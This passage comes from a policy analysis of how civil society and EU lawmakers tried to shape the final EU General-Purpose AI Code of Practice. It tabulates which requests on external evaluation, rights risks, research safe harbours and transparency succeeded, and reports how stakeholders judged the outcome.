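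A Commission presentation then suggested that the final text would drop the provisions on public transparency. Authors' and civil rights organisations protested in an open letter, which the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025) announced on 4 July. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) summarises a statement, probably the same letter, that focuses on the documents in which companies explain how they manage risks. The signatories wanted more of this material to be public and argued that the AI Act fully supported this.

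On 9 July, the day before publication, members of the European Parliament from several parties sent the Commission written questions about the removal of public transparency and the weakening of risk assessment (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). They also complained about how the changes were made. Most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, but nobody had consulted Parliament on it (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

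The published Code kept a duty to release summaries, but only under a necessity test close to the one CDT had criticised in March. The protests may have stopped the Commission from deleting the duty altogether, or the presentation may have made the change look more drastic than it was. Either way, the campaigners did not win back the second draft's preference for publication.

### Which requests succeeded

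| Request | Source | Success | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing by default | Soder and Oueslati, WITNESS | Mostly | The default for models in the strictest tier, with two exceptions |
| Exemption only after a four-week search | Soder and Oueslati | Partly | A public call open for 20 business days is an example of an early search, but there is also a similar-model exception |
| No exemption for "similarly safe" models | WITNESS | No | The exemption remains, with conditions |
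| Accredited evaluators | CAIDP, Soder and Oueslati | No | Signatories choose evaluators who meet the Code's criteria |
| Compulsory assessment of rights risks | Joint letter, the Act's negotiators, CDT, CAIDP | Partly | Signatories must consider these risks, but can find that they are not systemic |
| Outsiders who question a company's choice of risks | CDT | No | Evaluators test the model for risks the company has identified |
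| Safe harbours for research | CAIDP | Partly | No retaliation against researchers selected after release, if they meet the conditions |
| More publication | July campaigners, CDT | Mostly no | Summaries, if necessary for dealing with systemic risk |

It is unclear whether Soder and Oueslati influenced the search rule. Its 20 business days match the four weeks they asked for, but the second draft already had an exception for failed searches, and there is no evidence of where the drafters got the figure.

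The similar-model exception goes against what these organisations wanted. Campos gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which differ in size. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can concentrate its effort on Opus. Under Soder and Oueslati's proposal, all three would need outside evaluators unless the company searched and found none. WITNESS had reason to distrust an exception that the company decides on, but abolishing it would have spread the few available evaluators over many more models.

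The campaigners got perhaps half of what they wanted on fundamental rights. Signatories must consider risks to these rights, but a company could still exclude child sexual abuse material by arguing that much weaker models can produce it too. No outside evaluator would then have to test for it, even though it was one of the harms the joint letter was meant to address.

The Code's promise against retaliation covers only people whom a company selects to study a released model. CAIDP asked for "research safe harbors" without that limit.

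### How the campaigners judged the result

Campos calls the Code a major success. He expects it to give outside evaluators more bargaining power, because companies could previously stop working with anyone who was too critical, but he does not think it fully solves that problem. He most regrets the loss of whistleblower protection, which was in three drafts but not the last. He suspects a large company pushed for the cut but says he isn't sure.

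Soder and Prović (2025) are more cautious in *From Code to Compliance*. They think the Code's success depends on whether the AI Office can hire enough experts and withstand political pressure from the United States. They write that companies must do external evaluations "under specific circumstances", which understates the requirement, since the final text requires them unless an exception applies. Ema Prović worked at the AI Office, and the Commission could review the brief for accuracy and sensitive information, so the brief is not wholly independent.

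The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, took part in all four working groups. According to its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the final text reflects most of its recommendations. The Partnership welcomed external evaluation and the wider range of risks, including those to fundamental rights. For future versions, it wants more detailed guidance on evaluations before and after release, and robust safe harbours for evaluators.

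WITNESS found the final Code more balanced than the drafts but still thought it put companies' interests before civil society's requests. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS regrets the lack of a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation but praises the Code for requiring regular independent red-teaming and third-party audits. This praise is too generous, because the Code does not require an outside audit of the company's risk management.

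Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to the Code. Benifei said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, and that companies had received enough concessions to leave them no excuse for breaking the Code. He and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the text as a compromise, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. But both also joined Axel Voss and others in protesting against the late changes. Voss wrote that the group still considered the Code narrower than the Act.
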